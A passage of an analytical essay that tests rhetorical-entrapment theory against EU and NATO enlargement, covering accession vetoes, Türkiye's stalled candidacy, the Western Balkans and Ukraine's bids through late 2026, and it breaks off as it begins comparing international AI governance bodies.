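Among presidents who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower for one who had threatened to intervene than for one who had promised to stay out. Among those who sent troops, breaking a promise to stay out lowered approval by 12 points. Since the action was the same within each comparison, the difference came from what the president had said beforehand.

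But the penalty disappeared when the president backed out of a threat after receiving new information. That president was even more popular than one who had never made the threat. A follow-up survey found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on its own. By analogy, a government that had promised membership might be able to refuse it with little political damage if it could point to new evidence that the candidate was failing to meet the conditions, especially if the Commission agreed.

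*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a replication run in July and August 2021, again found a penalty for backing out of a threat but, unlike the original study, found none for breaking a promise to stay out. People may therefore care less about consistency in general than the original study suggested. Refusing a country membership after promising it is more like backing out, because the government fails to do something it said it would do. However, a military threat is a very different commitment from a promise of membership.

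The original sample was also younger, more male and better educated than the American public. More importantly, voters are not the main audience in Schimmelfennig's theory. A French government that broke its word to Poland might have become more popular at home while losing standing among its partners. Levy and colleagues found that respondents' disapproval was strongly related to whether they thought other countries would believe American promises in future. Ministers have more reason than voters to worry about this because they negotiate with the same partners year after year, but a survey of voters cannot measure how much that worry affects ministers' decisions.

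## Vetoes and stalled candidates

Vetoes are a better test of rhetorical entrapment than votes in favour, because a government that vetoes a candidate has decided to accept any disapproval from its partners. If the theory is right, any veto that the community's norms do not justify should come from a government that has moved away from those norms.

### Eleven vetoes

In the debate by Leuffen and colleagues, Ulrich Sedelmeier compared this expectation with the record. He collected formal vetoes at every stage, from recognising a candidate to ratifying its treaty, and counted temporary blocks as well as outright refusals. Ideally, he would have counted how often members vetoed accessions from which they expected to lose, but nobody can measure expected losses well enough.

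| Candidate | Vetoed by | Club | Period | Grounds the norms allow? | Had the vetoing member moved away from the norms? | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | France | EC | 1963 | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Britain | France | EC | 1967 | Partly | No | Unclear |
| North Macedonia | Greece | NATO | 2008–2018 | No | No | No |
| North Macedonia | Greece | EU | 2009–2018 | No | No | No |
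| Croatia | Slovenia | EU | 2008–2009 | No | No | No |
| Türkiye | Cyprus | EU | since 2009 | Yes | No | Yes |
| North Macedonia | France | EU | 2019–2020 | No | No | No |
| Albania | France, Denmark, Netherlands | EU | 2019–2020 | Partly | No | Unclear |
| North Macedonia | Bulgaria | EU | 2020–2022 | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Sweden | Türkiye | NATO | 2022–2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sweden | Hungary | NATO | 2022–2024 | No | Yes | Yes |

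Of the eleven vetoes, three fit the theory, four are unclear and four contradict it. Seven had no basis in the community's norms. Liberal democracies in good standing cast four of those seven, and these four contradict the theory because it predicts that such states will not cast vetoes without a basis in those norms.

Sedelmeier classifies Bulgaria's veto inconsistently. His table scores it as unclear because Bulgaria's own democracy was among the most troubled in the EU, but his conclusion lists it among four vetoes that seem to contradict the theory (he counts Greece's two vetoes as one). If the table also scored Bulgaria's veto as contradicting the theory, it would show five vetoes against the theory and three for it. Sedelmeier concludes that the theory still explains a good deal, but that shared values constrain members more loosely than it predicts.

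### Quarrels between neighbours

Greece objected to its neighbor calling itself "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region. It blocked the country's entry to NATO in 2008 and the start of its EU talks in 2009, and dropped its opposition only after the two governments agreed in 2018 on the name North Macedonia. Slovenia stopped Croatia from opening new chapters in its EU talks because of a dispute over their sea border. Bulgaria wanted constitutional guarantees for the Bulgarian minority in North Macedonia, and concessions on whether the Macedonian language and identity are distinct from Bulgarian ones.

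These governments used a neighbour's wish to join as leverage in a separate dispute. The bargaining explanation easily accounts for this, because the candidate had far more to gain from accession than the member did. A member can do this even if it would also benefit from the accession. Rhetorical entrapment, by contrast, concerns members that want to keep a candidate out but cannot say so. A government in a border dispute can sincerely say that it favours enlargement, so its critics have less inconsistency to expose.

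France's 2019 veto was different because France had no dispute with North Macedonia. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to reform the accession process before talks began, and spoke of strengthening the EU's institutions first. Sedelmeier finds this an unconvincing reason to block the opening of talks, since the EU would have years to reform while they continued. France had made a similar argument in 1997, but insisted then that it did not want to block anyone.

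Macron also complained that Albania had done too little about corruption and organised crime. Denmark and the Netherlands joined the veto against Albania but not against North Macedonia. This is modest evidence that norms still mattered to these two governments, since they blocked only the country they had a respectable argument against.

### Sweden's wait

Sweden and Finland applied to NATO together in 2022. Finland joined in April 2023, but Türkiye and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry until March 2024. The two candidates hardly differed by NATO's published standard, so the delay had more to do with what Türkiye and Hungary wanted. Türkiye wanted Sweden to clamp down on the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the United States to approve a sale of F-16 fighter jets, and the EU to revive Türkiye's own membership bid. Hungary gave its allies no substantive reason but told its voters it was responding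 to Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy.

In the same debate, Thomas Risse writes that Finland and Sweden's attempts at entrapment had no effect on either government. He considers the final deals purely transactional, with Türkiye adding one demand after another.

Sedelmeier counts both vetoes as consistent with entrapment theory because the theory exempts governments that have moved away from the community's values. The exemption is fair, since observers had documented Hungary's democratic decline years before 2022. But the bargaining explanation accounts for both vetoes without an exemption. It also explains the third supposed success, in which Cyprus blocked Türkiye because Türkiye did not recognise it as a state. Cyprus had an obvious interest in doing so as well as a respectable argument, so this case, like the two vetoes, does not favour entrapment over bargaining.

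### Whether the norm itself changed

Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are rare and make a poor sample. A member that dislikes the next step usually says so informally, and the EU's institutions then avoid putting it to a decision. The members also decide together, at least once a year, not to move some country forward. Many of those refusals concerned countries that fell short on democracy, as the theory expects. Others would count against the theory, and he cites the EU's long refusal to offer Ukraine a prospect of membership. A complete test would also include decisions to admit.

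This is a reasonable objection, though it does not necessarily help him. A government that objects in private does not have to defend its reasons in public, so the reasons behind informal objections may be less respectable than those behind formal ones.

He also argues that many of the awkward vetoes came either before the EU had a liberal democratic membership norm or after agreement on it had collapsed. The argument relies on Daniel Thomas's research. Thomas (2017), in *Beyond identity*, used minutes, position papers and speeches to trace what the Community's politicians thought its members had to have in common:

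| Period | States considered eligible | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | Non-communist European states | The six founders chose a broad membership clause |
| 1962–1969 | Non-communist parliamentary democracies | A report by the Community's parliamentary assembly |
| 1970–2005 | Liberal democracies that respect human rights | The response to Greece's military coup of 1967 |
| After 2005 | No agreed answer | Disputes over culture and the EU's capacity to absorb members |

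The founders deliberately left democracy out of the membership requirements. A 1957 working paper compared their draft with an abandoned 1953 treaty that would have required new members to guarantee human rights, and they still chose to admit "any European state". In 1959 the Commission was willing to offer association or membership to Portugal, then a repressive dictatorship.

Willi Birkelbach, a German social democrat whom the Nazis had imprisoned, helped change this. In his December 1961 report for the assembly, he stated that only democracies could join. The French and German governments wanted closer ties with Franco's Spain, but neither criticised the report, even in private. Thomas attributes their silence to the fact that the report closely matched their own constitutions and their commitments in the Council of Europe. This looks very much like entrapment, and the evidence comes from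 internal records as well as public statements.

Thomas's dates give Schimmelfennig's reply considerable support. Of the eleven vetoes, two came before 1970 and nine after 2005, so none fell in the period when the Community grew from six members to twenty-five. Members did withhold approval in that period to get better terms, as Greece did over Spain and Portugal, so compensation may also help explain why there were no lasting vetoes.

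The reply works less well for the 1960s. Britain was a non-communist parliamentary democracy, so it was eligible under both of the early norms. President Charles de Gaulle had to object on other grounds, including that Britain wanted to renegotiate the Community's treaty and was too attached to the United States. Birkelbach's report required applicants to support political union, so British reluctance was a legitimate concern, though a strange one for de Gaulle, who was himself trying to keep power with national governments. Thomas's history also covers only the EU, so it does not apply to Greece's veto in NATO.

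This reply risks making the theory impossible to refute. If every unjustified veto by a democracy is taken as proof that the norm has lapsed, no veto can count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this only by establishing when the norm held without using the vetoes as evidence. Thomas recommends giving less weight to what politicians say while arguing about a particular applicant, because such statements may be self-serving. But his evidence for the period after 2005 includes few internal documents and relies heavily on the argument over Türkiye. He also cites hard bargaining and deadlock as signs that the norm had broken down, although these are the outcomes the breakdown is supposed to explain.

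However, Thomas published his dates before France and Bulgaria cast their vetoes in 2019 and 2020, so he did not choose the dates to explain those vetoes away. The same argument does not apply to the Greek and Slovenian vetoes, which came before he published.

Accepting the reply also makes the theory less useful, because if rhetorical entrapment needs a consensus that ended in 2005, it can explain Poland's admission but gives later candidates little reason to think they can shame members into admitting them. Thomas himself gives norms more weight than this suggests. In his 2021 book, he argues that membership norms have shifted but have consistently been decisive, outweighing members' worries about their economies, according to Gilbert's *Two vistas on the remaking of Europe* (2024).

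### Türkiye's long candidacy

Türkiye's bid shows how an earlier promise can advance a candidacy without securing membership. In a 1963 association agreement, the Community promised to examine the possibility of Turkish accession. By the late 1990s, few governments wanted to go further. Türkiye was poorer and more agricultural than any member, its democracy was unstable, and it was on course to become the EU's largest state. In March 1997, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament described the EU as a Christian community and ruled out admitting a Muslim country. That December, EU leaders left Türkiye off their list of candidates, officially because it did not meet the Copenhagen criteria, not because of its religion.

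In 1999, EU leaders recognised Türkiye as a candidate, two years after refusing to do so, although its human rights record had hardly improved. Shame explains little of this reversal. Türkiye had suspended talks on Cyprus and threatened to block the EU's use of NATO facilities. Germany's new government was also more supportive of Türkiye's bid, and Greece's new foreign minister hoped that including Türkiye would ease the two countries' disputes.

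Whatever the motives, the decision committed the EU to judging Türkiye by the same criteria as other candidates, and the Commission would assess its progress. In December 2002 EU leaders promised to open talks "without delay" if they decided two years later, on the Commission's advice, that Türkiye met the political criteria. The Turkish government responded by reforming the courts, strengthening civilian control of the army and expanding Kurdish rights. The governing party also had its own reason for these reforms, because they weakened state institutions that its secular rivals controlled. In 2004 the Commission recommended opening talks.

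By 2005, opposition to Turkish membership was growing. French and Dutch voters rejected the EU's proposed constitution that year, and many politicians read the results as a verdict on enlargement too. Angela Merkel, who was about to become German chancellor, had campaigned for a "privileged partnership" with Türkiye instead of membership. Cyprus, which had a territorial conflict with Türkiye, had gained a veto by joining the EU. Opponents tried and failed to write an alternative to membership into the terms of the negotiations, which opened in October 2005.

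The opponents' agreement to open accession talks with Türkiye is good evidence that a promise can bind reluctant governments, because they had vetoes, strong reasons to object and public opinion on their side. However, accession itself was many years away, and any of them could still stop it. Türkiye's importance to European security also gave them a selfish reason to avoid a rupture.

Türkiye's accession talks stalled within about a year. Türkiye had signed a protocol extending its customs union with the EU to Cyprus, but it refused to admit Cypriot ships and aircraft. In December 2006 the member states agreed to leave eight negotiating chapters unopened and to close none until Türkiye complied. Türkiye's supporters could hardly object, because they had argued that the EU must keep its promises to a candidate that met its commitments.

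EU members then felt less obliged to admit Türkiye as President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's rule became more authoritarian, and his government had less to gain from reform once membership became less likely. In 2016 the EU and Türkiye agreed to revive the process as part of a deal on refugees, not in response to Turkish reforms. The Council froze the negotiations in 2018 without formally ending them.

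Thomas (2014), in *Past Is Not Prologue*, objects to explaining Türkiye's stalled candidacy by events inside the country. He argues that European leaders had changed their idea of who belonged, so even substantial reforms would probably not have secured membership. Turkish reform slowed at almost the same time as the EU's consensus broke down, so we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered more. If a democratic Türkiye renewed its bid, the EU's response would be a much better test.

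### When voters are listening

Fear of voters can reverse the result of the earlier invented example, in which a member approved an accession treaty because it would lose 3 by consenting and 4 by refusing. If consenting would also lose it votes at home worth 2, its total loss from consenting rises to 5, and it refuses even though its partners disapprove as much as before.

Governments can also cite their voters as a respectable excuse for blocking a candidate. In 2006, French President Jacques Chirac said that citizens should be able to say whether they accepted a new member. A community of democracies cannot easily condemn a government for listening to its electorate, because that government is appealing to the same values that the candidates invoke.

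Governments can proceed with enlargement even when it is unpopular. Sedelmeier points out that they largely ignored the public's fairly negative view of the 2004 enlargement. He thinks politicians are now more vulnerable because populist parties can mobilise voters against enlargement. These parties could do so even though most people in the EU favour further enlargement, since a party needs only a committed minority to threaten a government. In November 2026 Croatia's prime minister warned that French elections could derail enlargement, according to Euronews' *North Macedonia leader snaps over Bulgaria's demands* (2026) and related coverage.

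### The Western Balkans in late 2026

Schimmelfennig argues that shaming has worked poorly in the Western Balkans partly because the candidates there have never been as democratic as the Central European countries were when they joined. This is a fair point about the region, but it explains North Macedonia's troubles less well. Antoaneta Dimitrova notes that vetoes blocked the country's progress even after far-reaching reforms, and that this damaged the EU's credibility.

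Bulgaria lifted its veto in 2022, after the EU made Bulgaria's main demand a condition for the next stage of talks. North Macedonia must first amend its constitution to recognise Bulgarians as one of the country's communities. Defenders of this requirement can present it as minority protection, which is among the Copenhagen criteria. A published standard is supposed to help candidates hold members to their word, but here it made a member's demand easier to justify.

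Vreme's *Severna Makedonija i EU* (2026) reported that North Macedonia had still not opened its first cluster of negotiating chapters in November 2026. Its government wanted guarantees before it conceded anything more, according to OBCT's *North Macedonia* (2026). In September the prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, offered to change the constitution, with the change taking effect only after every EU member had ratified the country's accession, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026).

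The offer makes sense for North Macedonia, which changed its name to satisfy Greece and then faced vetoes from France and Bulgaria. A candidate has little reason to make another concession if it cannot be sure that it will be the last. By early December, an action plan on minority rights had become a test of trust before the constitutional change, according to Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026).

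Greece still has complaints about its neighbours North Macedonia and Albania. Gaveas (2026), in *ΕΕ*, reported that the Commission had recorded that North Macedonian officials breached the 2018 agreement on their country's name. The Commission also noted that Greece links Albania's progress towards membership to the rights of the Greek minority there.

Albania and Montenegro have nevertheless improved their preparation in most chapters over the past year, while the rest of the region stagnated, according to *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (European Western Balkans, 2026). *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Montenegro could close its remaining chapters by the end of 2026 if the member states agree, and that work on its accession treaty is well under way.

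Montenegro's admission to the EU would do little to settle whether rhetorical entrapment or socialization better explains enlargement. The country has just over 600,000 people, so admitting it would place almost no burden on existing members, and both explanations predict that they would admit such a candidate if it met the criteria. A veto would be more informative, especially from a healthy democracy with no complaint about Montenegro's reforms.

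## Ukraine's appeals to the EU and NATO

Admitting Montenegro would place almost no burden on existing members. Ukraine is a harder test, because its admission would strain the EU's budget and could draw NATO into a war with Russia. Ukraine has also appealed to both organizations in much the same terms, so we can compare their responses. By December 2026, Ukraine and the EU were negotiating on most of EU law. NATO had promised Ukraine membership more than eighteen years earlier but had still not invited it to join.

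### NATO's promise

At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, US President George W. Bush wanted the allies to give Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, which prepares candidates for entry through advice and regular review. Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day* reports that Germany, France and some smaller members refused, saying that neither country was ready and that the plan could antagonise Russia. To soften the refusal, the leaders declared, "We agreed today that these countries will become members of NATO." The passage sets no date, as Civil.ge's *What NATO Summit Declaration Says on Georgia* shows. The next day the allies repeated the promise to Ukraine's president, Viktor Yushchenko, in NATO's *Joint Statement* (2008).

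This wording was firmer than the EU's 1993 promise, which depended on the candidates meeting conditions, but it required less of the reluctant allies. An action plan would have brought regular reviews, and at each one Germany and France would have had to explain why Ukraine was still not ready. They accepted the promise but not the plan, and so avoided a series of small steps like the one that, in Schimmelfennig's account, led the EU's reluctant members to concede more than they wanted.

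Ukraine pressed its claim intermittently. It adopted non-alignment in 2010, dropped it in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea, and formally applied to NATO in September 2022. In their Washington declaration of July 2024, the allies called Ukraine's path to membership "irreversible" but made an invitation depend on their agreement and on Ukraine meeting conditions, as Savenko (2026) recounts in *Рютте повторил обещание Украине*, so each ally kept its veto.

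The American position hardened in February 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told allies in Brussels that NATO membership for Ukraine was not a realistic outcome of a peace settlement. A draft American peace plan that became public that November would have permanently ruled out NATO membership but accepted that Ukraine could join the EU.

NATO's summit declarations also became much shorter, going from nearly forty points in 2024 to six in Ankara in July 2026, according to DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026). The Ukraine paragraph of NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) promises "unwavering support" but does not mention membership. The allies pledged €70 billion in military equipment, assistance and training for 2026, and at least as much for 2027. President Donald Trump had by then warmed to Zelenskyy because of Ukraine's battlefield successes, according to the Istanbul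 Policy Center (2026), but membership did not return to the text.

News.at's *Rutte* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026, after Zelenskyy again asked for admission, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Ukraine had a prospect of membership but that the allies were not unanimous. On 1 December he again called Ukraine's path to membership irreversible and acknowledged that the 32 members had no consensus, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The promise still seems to influence what NATO's officials say, since none of them has withdrawn it, but it has not made the allies act.

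### The EU's steps

The EU had promised Ukraine less, having designed its Neighbourhood Policy of 2004 and its Eastern Partnership of 2009 for neighbours it did not expect to admit. Antoaneta Dimitrova recalls in the debate by Leuffen and colleagues that Ukraine's bid seemed hopeless when it applied on 28 February 2022, the fifth day of Russia's full-scale invasion. Yet the Commission delivered its opinion only about two months after sending Ukraine its questionnaire, and in June the EU's leaders made Ukraine and Moldova candidates.

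| Date | NATO | EU |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | Promises membership, without an action plan | |
| 2014 | | Signs an association agreement |
| February 2022 | | Receives Ukraine's application |
| June 2022 | | Grants candidate status |
| September 2022 | Receives Ukraine's application | |
| December 2023 | | Decides to open talks |
| June 2024 | | Formally opens talks |
| July 2024 | Calls the path "irreversible" | |
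| June 2026 | | Opens the first cluster of chapters |
| July 2026 | Leaves membership out of its summit declaration | Opens a second cluster |
| October 2026 | | Opens two more clusters |
| December 2026 | Still has no consensus on an invitation | Has two clusters left to open |

The EU now groups its negotiating chapters into six clusters, the first of which covers "fundamentals" such as courts and rights. A second, on external relations, opened on 14 July 2026, according to the Ukrainian government's newspaper, Uriadovyi Kurier. On 13 October the Council of the EU announced the opening of the clusters on the internal market and on competitiveness. That brought the number of open chapters to 24 out of 33, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026).

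The nine chapters still closed include agriculture, regional policy and the budget, which account for most of the cost to existing members. Ukraine hopes to open them at a ministers' meeting on 15 December, before elections in several member states make agreement harder. The Commission has suggested finishing the technical talks with Moldova in 2028 and with Ukraine in 2029, h.ua reported, although an EU official would not confirm any date. Kyiv worries that the two bids will no longer advance together, as they have so far.

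Opening an accession chapter does not oblige any member to pay for anything, and members are already finding it harder to agree on the money. In November, The New Union Post called enlargement and external action the "sacrificial lambs" of António Costa's negotiating draft for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. In the 1990s, members similarly found it easier to endorse accession than to allow more imports of beef and steel.

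### Zelenskyy's speeches and the replies

Dimitrova argues that Zelenskyy's speeches were rhetorical action. In 2023 he told the European Parliament that Ukraine was defending the European way of life. Speaking to the British parliament a day earlier, he had praised the "strong British character" and recalled how both peoples had overcome the fear of war. He tailored each appeal to what the audience admired in itself. Dimitrova adds that his words were persuasive because Ukrainians were fighting, and that Ukrainian civic groups lobbied alongside him.

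Zelenskyy also tried to make any refusal public. In the spring of 2022, Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte addressed the Ukrainian parliament but avoided taking a position on Ukraine's EU candidacy. According to *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, Zelenskyy said he had asked Rutte to state publicly whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU. The Dutch government accepted Ukraine's candidacy that June. The episode fits entrapment well, because the Dutch were reluctant and had earlier insisted that association gave Ukraine no prospect of membership. But we have only Zelenskyy's account of the conversation, and Dutch voters' sympathy for Ukraine could also explain the change.

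Dimitrova finds further evidence in the replies of EU leaders, who adopted Zelenskyy's link between the war and European values. In May 2022 Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, told him that Ukrainians were "fighting for our common European principles, values and democratic rights". In August 2023 Michel urged the EU to be ready for new members by 2030 and agreed with the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that Europe must keep its promises. Dimitrova treats the target date as a sign of entrapment, because a date makes a commitment harder to abandon.

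The replies show that the argument had become standard, but they are weak evidence that it trapped anyone. Michel chaired the leaders' meetings but had no vote, and nothing suggests that he wanted to refuse Ukraine. The reluctant governments' own papers from June 2022 would be better evidence.

### Whether the war alone explains the change

The obvious rival explanation is that Russia frightened the EU into enlarging. Dimitrova thinks this geopolitical shift may have been necessary but was not sufficient, for three main reasons:

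- The EU already saw Russian interference and growing Chinese influence in the Western Balkans. It revised its enlargement policy in 2018 and 2020, yet accession there did not speed up.
- Russia seized Crimea in 2014, just after Ukrainians had risked their lives in mass protests for a European future. The EU still did not offer Ukraine membership.
- Governments could respond to the invasion without offering membership. The United States, Britain and Canada sent support, and Ukraine's most urgent needs were weapons and a NATO guarantee.

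She also compares Ukraine with Georgia, which Russia invaded in 2008. Georgia's leaders did not link their defence to European democracy as powerfully, and the EU responded much less decisively.

These comparisons show that a Russian threat did not always lead to an offer of membership, but not that the speeches made the difference in 2022, because the threat was also far greater then than in the earlier cases. In 2014, neither the Russian threat nor Ukrainians' powerful appeal to European values led the EU to offer membership, which it did only after a much larger war broke out. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which a country suffered a full-scale invasion but made no such appeal, and there isn't one.

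The EU's treatment of other candidates suggests that the speeches mattered less. Moldova gained candidate status together with Ukraine, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed six months later despite evident shortcomings, though neither was fighting Russia. Ukraine's appeals may have led the EU to accept all three, since it could hardly tell older applicants to wait while a newcomer overtook them. But governments that simply wanted to keep their neighbours out of Russian control would have made the same choices.

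Support for Ukraine also weakened when it hurt domestic groups. Poland was among Ukraine's strongest backers, but in September 2023 Poland, Hungary and Slovakia banned imports of Ukrainian grain to protect their farmers. Polish leaders did not turn against Ukraine's membership, and Dimitrova thinks their own earlier statements still influenced them. The theory predicts this combination, but farmers also had less reason to fight an accession that was years away than grain that was already arriving.

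### Hungary before and after its election

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, threatened for weeks to veto opening talks with Ukraine. At the summit in December 2023 he left the room, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open them without him. The Commission released €10.2 billion in EU funds for Hungary that it had frozen over breaches of the rule of law. Its official reason was that Hungary had reformed its courts, but Dimitrova describes the release as part of a deal.

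This is the clearest evidence for bargaining in Ukraine's case, because a member that opposed the step got money and stopped blocking it. There is no comparable sign that anyone paid the other reluctant governments, so shame, fear or sympathy may still explain their consent. But the decision had to be unanimous, so it depended on the one government that Zelenskyy's arguments had not persuaded.

In 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky tried to shame Viktor Orbán by challenging him by name to visit the Budapest memorial to Jews whom Hungarian fascists shot on the bank of the Danube. Thomas Risse argues that this failed because Orbán did not care about the community's opinion, and adds that such leaders can use liberal language for their own ends. Orbán invoked self-determination against the EU, and Vladimir Putin claimed to be protecting the human rights of Russians when he invaded Ukraine.

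The payment, if it was one, secured only one step in the accession process. Talks formally opened in June 2024, but Hungary then blocked the opening of the first cluster of negotiating chapters. A bargaining theorist would expect this, because a member whose consent the EU needs at every stage can demand payment for it more than once.

Péter Magyar came to power in Hungary's 2026 election. On 4 June he announced that Hungary would let the first cluster of accession negotiations open, after Kyiv had agreed to protect the language, education, culture and political rights of the Hungarian minority in Transcarpathia, in western Ukraine. Xinhua's *Hungary greenlights Ukraine's EU accession negotiations after minority rights progress* (2026) also quotes the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, welcoming steps that would bring Hungary back to the core of the EU.

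In October Hungary's new government still used the veto to hold up the next two clusters until there was a further agreement on the minority, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026). On 12 October, the day before the clusters opened, Ukraine's parliament passed a law on the education rights of minorities, which h.ua's *ЄС відкрив для України 2-й і 3-й переговорні кластери* (2026) lists among the steps tied to Hungary's conditions.

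The change of government in Hungary does not clearly favor Risse's explanation over the bargaining one. Magyar wanted Europe's approval, unlike the leader he replaced, but he also gained from the June breakthrough. *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes it as a compromise in which Hungary secured recognition of long-standing concerns.

Hungary's demand did change in kind. Magyar's demand concerned minority rights, which are one of the Copenhagen criteria, so it was a respectable ground for delay, and Ukraine could meet it by passing a law. Such a veto is consistent with entrapment theory. It would be easier to tell whether the norms constrained Magyar if Ukraine had met the demand and Hungary still had a strong material reason to refuse.

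### A right to join for those who defend Europe

Schimmelfennig agrees that Ukraine used rhetorical action, but he thinks it appealed to a different norm than Poland had. Zelenskyy spoke mostly about defending freedom and Europe, and much less about Ukraine's progress against corruption. When EU leaders explained their 2022 decisions, they did not discuss whether the candidates had reformed enough.

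Schimmelfennig infers from this that a modified membership norm is emerging, under which countries earn a right to join by defending the post-Cold War European order and resisting Russian control. He compares it to the Community's original anti-communist norm. Democracy ratings give his view some support, because the candidates' scores had not improved overall in the run-up to the decisions, and only Moldova came close to the score of Croatia, the newest member.

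This norm is hard to distinguish from self-interest, because a state that resists Russia is also useful to its neighbours. In *Europe's geopolitical test*, Vachudova argues that enlargement has become a strategic necessity as the United States turns away from Europe, and that Ukraine's membership would let the EU cooperate more closely with the continent's most capable armed forces. On her account, members would gain something from Ukraine that they could not have gained from Poland in 1993. She adds that enlargement will work only if the EU also defends liberal democracy.

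Schimmelfennig replies that enlargement is not an efficient response to a military threat, so it makes more sense as a way of marking who belongs to the community. NATO's behaviour is hard to reconcile with this argument. If fighting for Europe's order earns a right to join, it should count at least as much in NATO as in the EU, because NATO is a military alliance and most of its European members also belong to the EU. The allies praise Ukraine for contributing to their security but have still not invited it to join.

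The EU's response to Ukrainian refugees also strengthens Sandra Lavenex's charge of organised hypocrisy in refugee policy. The EU took in Ukrainians fairly smoothly while member states were putting up fences against people from outside Europe. Both groups could appeal to a commitment to protect people in danger, so the strength of that commitment does not explain the difference in treatment.

Schimmelfennig attributes the difference partly to Ukraine being a possible member state. This fits how governments behaved, but it also suggests that general human rights influenced them less than a sense of who counts as European. Lavenex fears that war will strengthen this exclusive identity. Schimmelfennig sees little sign so far that leaders define Europe by ethnicity.

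### Why the two clubs responded differently

NATO promised Ukraine membership earlier and more explicitly than the EU did, yet the EU has moved further towards admitting it. If public commitments bound governments regardless of the consequences, we would expect NATO to have moved further. The simplest explanation is that honouring NATO's promise could mean war with Russia, and governments will accept embarrassment to avoid that.

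The earlier invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose refusing Ukraine would bring a member of either organization a loss of 4 in standing. Admitting Ukraine to the EU would bring a loss of 3, so the member consents. Now suppose a war with Russia would bring a loss of 1,000, and admitting Ukraine to NATO would raise the chance of war by one percentage point. The expected loss from admission is 10, which is more than 4, so the member refuses. It would refuse even if the chance rose by only half a percentage point, because the expected loss would still be 5.

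An ally might instead believe that a security guarantee would deter Russia and make war less likely. It would then want to admit Ukraine even without being shamed into it. NATO members therefore disagree partly about what Russia would do, and appeals to shared values cannot settle that question.

The burdens of enlargement also fall on members at different times in the two organizations. EU members can open every negotiating chapter and still refuse to sign an accession treaty, and a treaty could delay the expensive parts of membership for years. NATO has fewer steps between promising membership and granting it, and the duty to assist a new ally under attack begins as soon as it joins. The EU treaty also has a mutual defence clause obliging members to aid a member that is the victim of armed aggression by all the means in their power. EU governments may worry more about that clause as accession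 gets closer.

So the comparison suggests that words bind less as the cost of keeping them rises, but several other differences could produce the same contrast:

- The clubs have reached different stages. The EU has opened talks, while NATO would have to issue an invitation, which is much closer to admission. The EU might also stop when it has to admit Ukraine.
- The United States belongs only to NATO. In 2008 it pushed for Ukraine's action plan and Germany and France resisted, and since 2025 it has itself opposed membership. If NATO enlarges only when Washington leads, it would have stalled even at a lower cost.
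- The published standards differ. NATO's treaty asks whether a new member would contribute to the security of the area, so an ally can argue that a country at war does not qualify. The EU's criteria give less support to that objection.
- The two decisions affect each other. Governments unwilling to offer a NATO guarantee may have supported EU membership as a substitute, and the American draft plan of 2025 combined the two in exactly this way.

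Of the EU's 27 members, 23 also belong to NATO, which limits how far differences in membership can explain the two organizations' responses to Ukraine. Germany, for example, resisted giving Ukraine a NATO Membership Action Plan in 2008 but accepted it as an EU candidate in 2022. Those decisions were fourteen years apart, and Russia's full-scale invasion came between them, so the best evidence would be what the same governments said in private about both bids after 2022.

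### Membership in stages

If cost is the obstacle, the EU could reduce it by admitting Ukraine with fewer rights at first. Schimmelfennig argues in *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU's enlargement dilemma* that the EU faces conflicting demands. It started negotiations quickly for geopolitical reasons, but its procedure still requires "irreversible achievements" in courts, democracy and administration. Candidates with weak institutions, some of them under Russian attack, may take so long to meet this requirement that their voters lose interest. Admitting them anyway would damage policies that depend on honest courts and competent officials.

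Schimmelfennig objects that the EU's current remedy, gradual integration, includes no roadmap to accession. He proposes differentiated membership instead. A candidate that shares the EU's basic values and sides with it against Russia would become a member soon, but would gain some rights and benefits only as its institutions improved.

This extends the discriminatory membership that earlier newcomers accepted. Limits on Polish workers ended after a set number of years, but these limits would end only when the member met the conditions. The EU would therefore keep some of the leverage that it lost over Hungary and Poland after they joined.

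The proposal could also win over reluctant members. For example, if a member would lose 5 from Ukraine's full admission and 4 in standing from refusing it, the member would refuse. If withholding farm subsidies and regional funds from Ukraine for some years reduced the member's loss from admission to 2, it would consent, even if its leaders had said nothing new about Ukraine.

Much would depend on who decided when a new member had earned its remaining rights. If every member had to agree, a neighbour could keep making demands after accession, as Bulgaria and Hungary have done while a country was still a candidate. Schimmelfennig also leaves open whether a partial member would have a veto from the first day. Existing members might hesitate to give one to a state whose institutions they did not yet trust, but without one, Ukraine could not stop them from postponing its full rights indefinitely.

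NATO can withhold less from a new member than the EU can. West Germany joined in 1955 while Germany was divided, and in November 2024 Zelenskyy suggested that NATO first protect the territory Kyiv controlled. The allies would then have no duty to recover occupied land, but they would still have to respond if Russia attacked the rest of Ukraine, which is the risk the reluctant allies want to avoid.

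## What AI bodies have said about membership

Joining the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) costs a country €20,000 a year and creates no legal obligations. Its members therefore risk very little when they admit a newcomer, whereas admitting Ukraine could draw NATO into a war. The other international bodies that governments have set up for AI also commit their members to little. They hold meetings, share research and agree on principles. An AI agency that could inspect laboratories is still only a proposal.

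Most of these bodies profess openness, and GPAI also professes democratic values. An excluded government could quote those words back to them, as Poland and Czechoslovakia did with the Community.

| Body | Stated purpose | Who takes part | At the start | Later |
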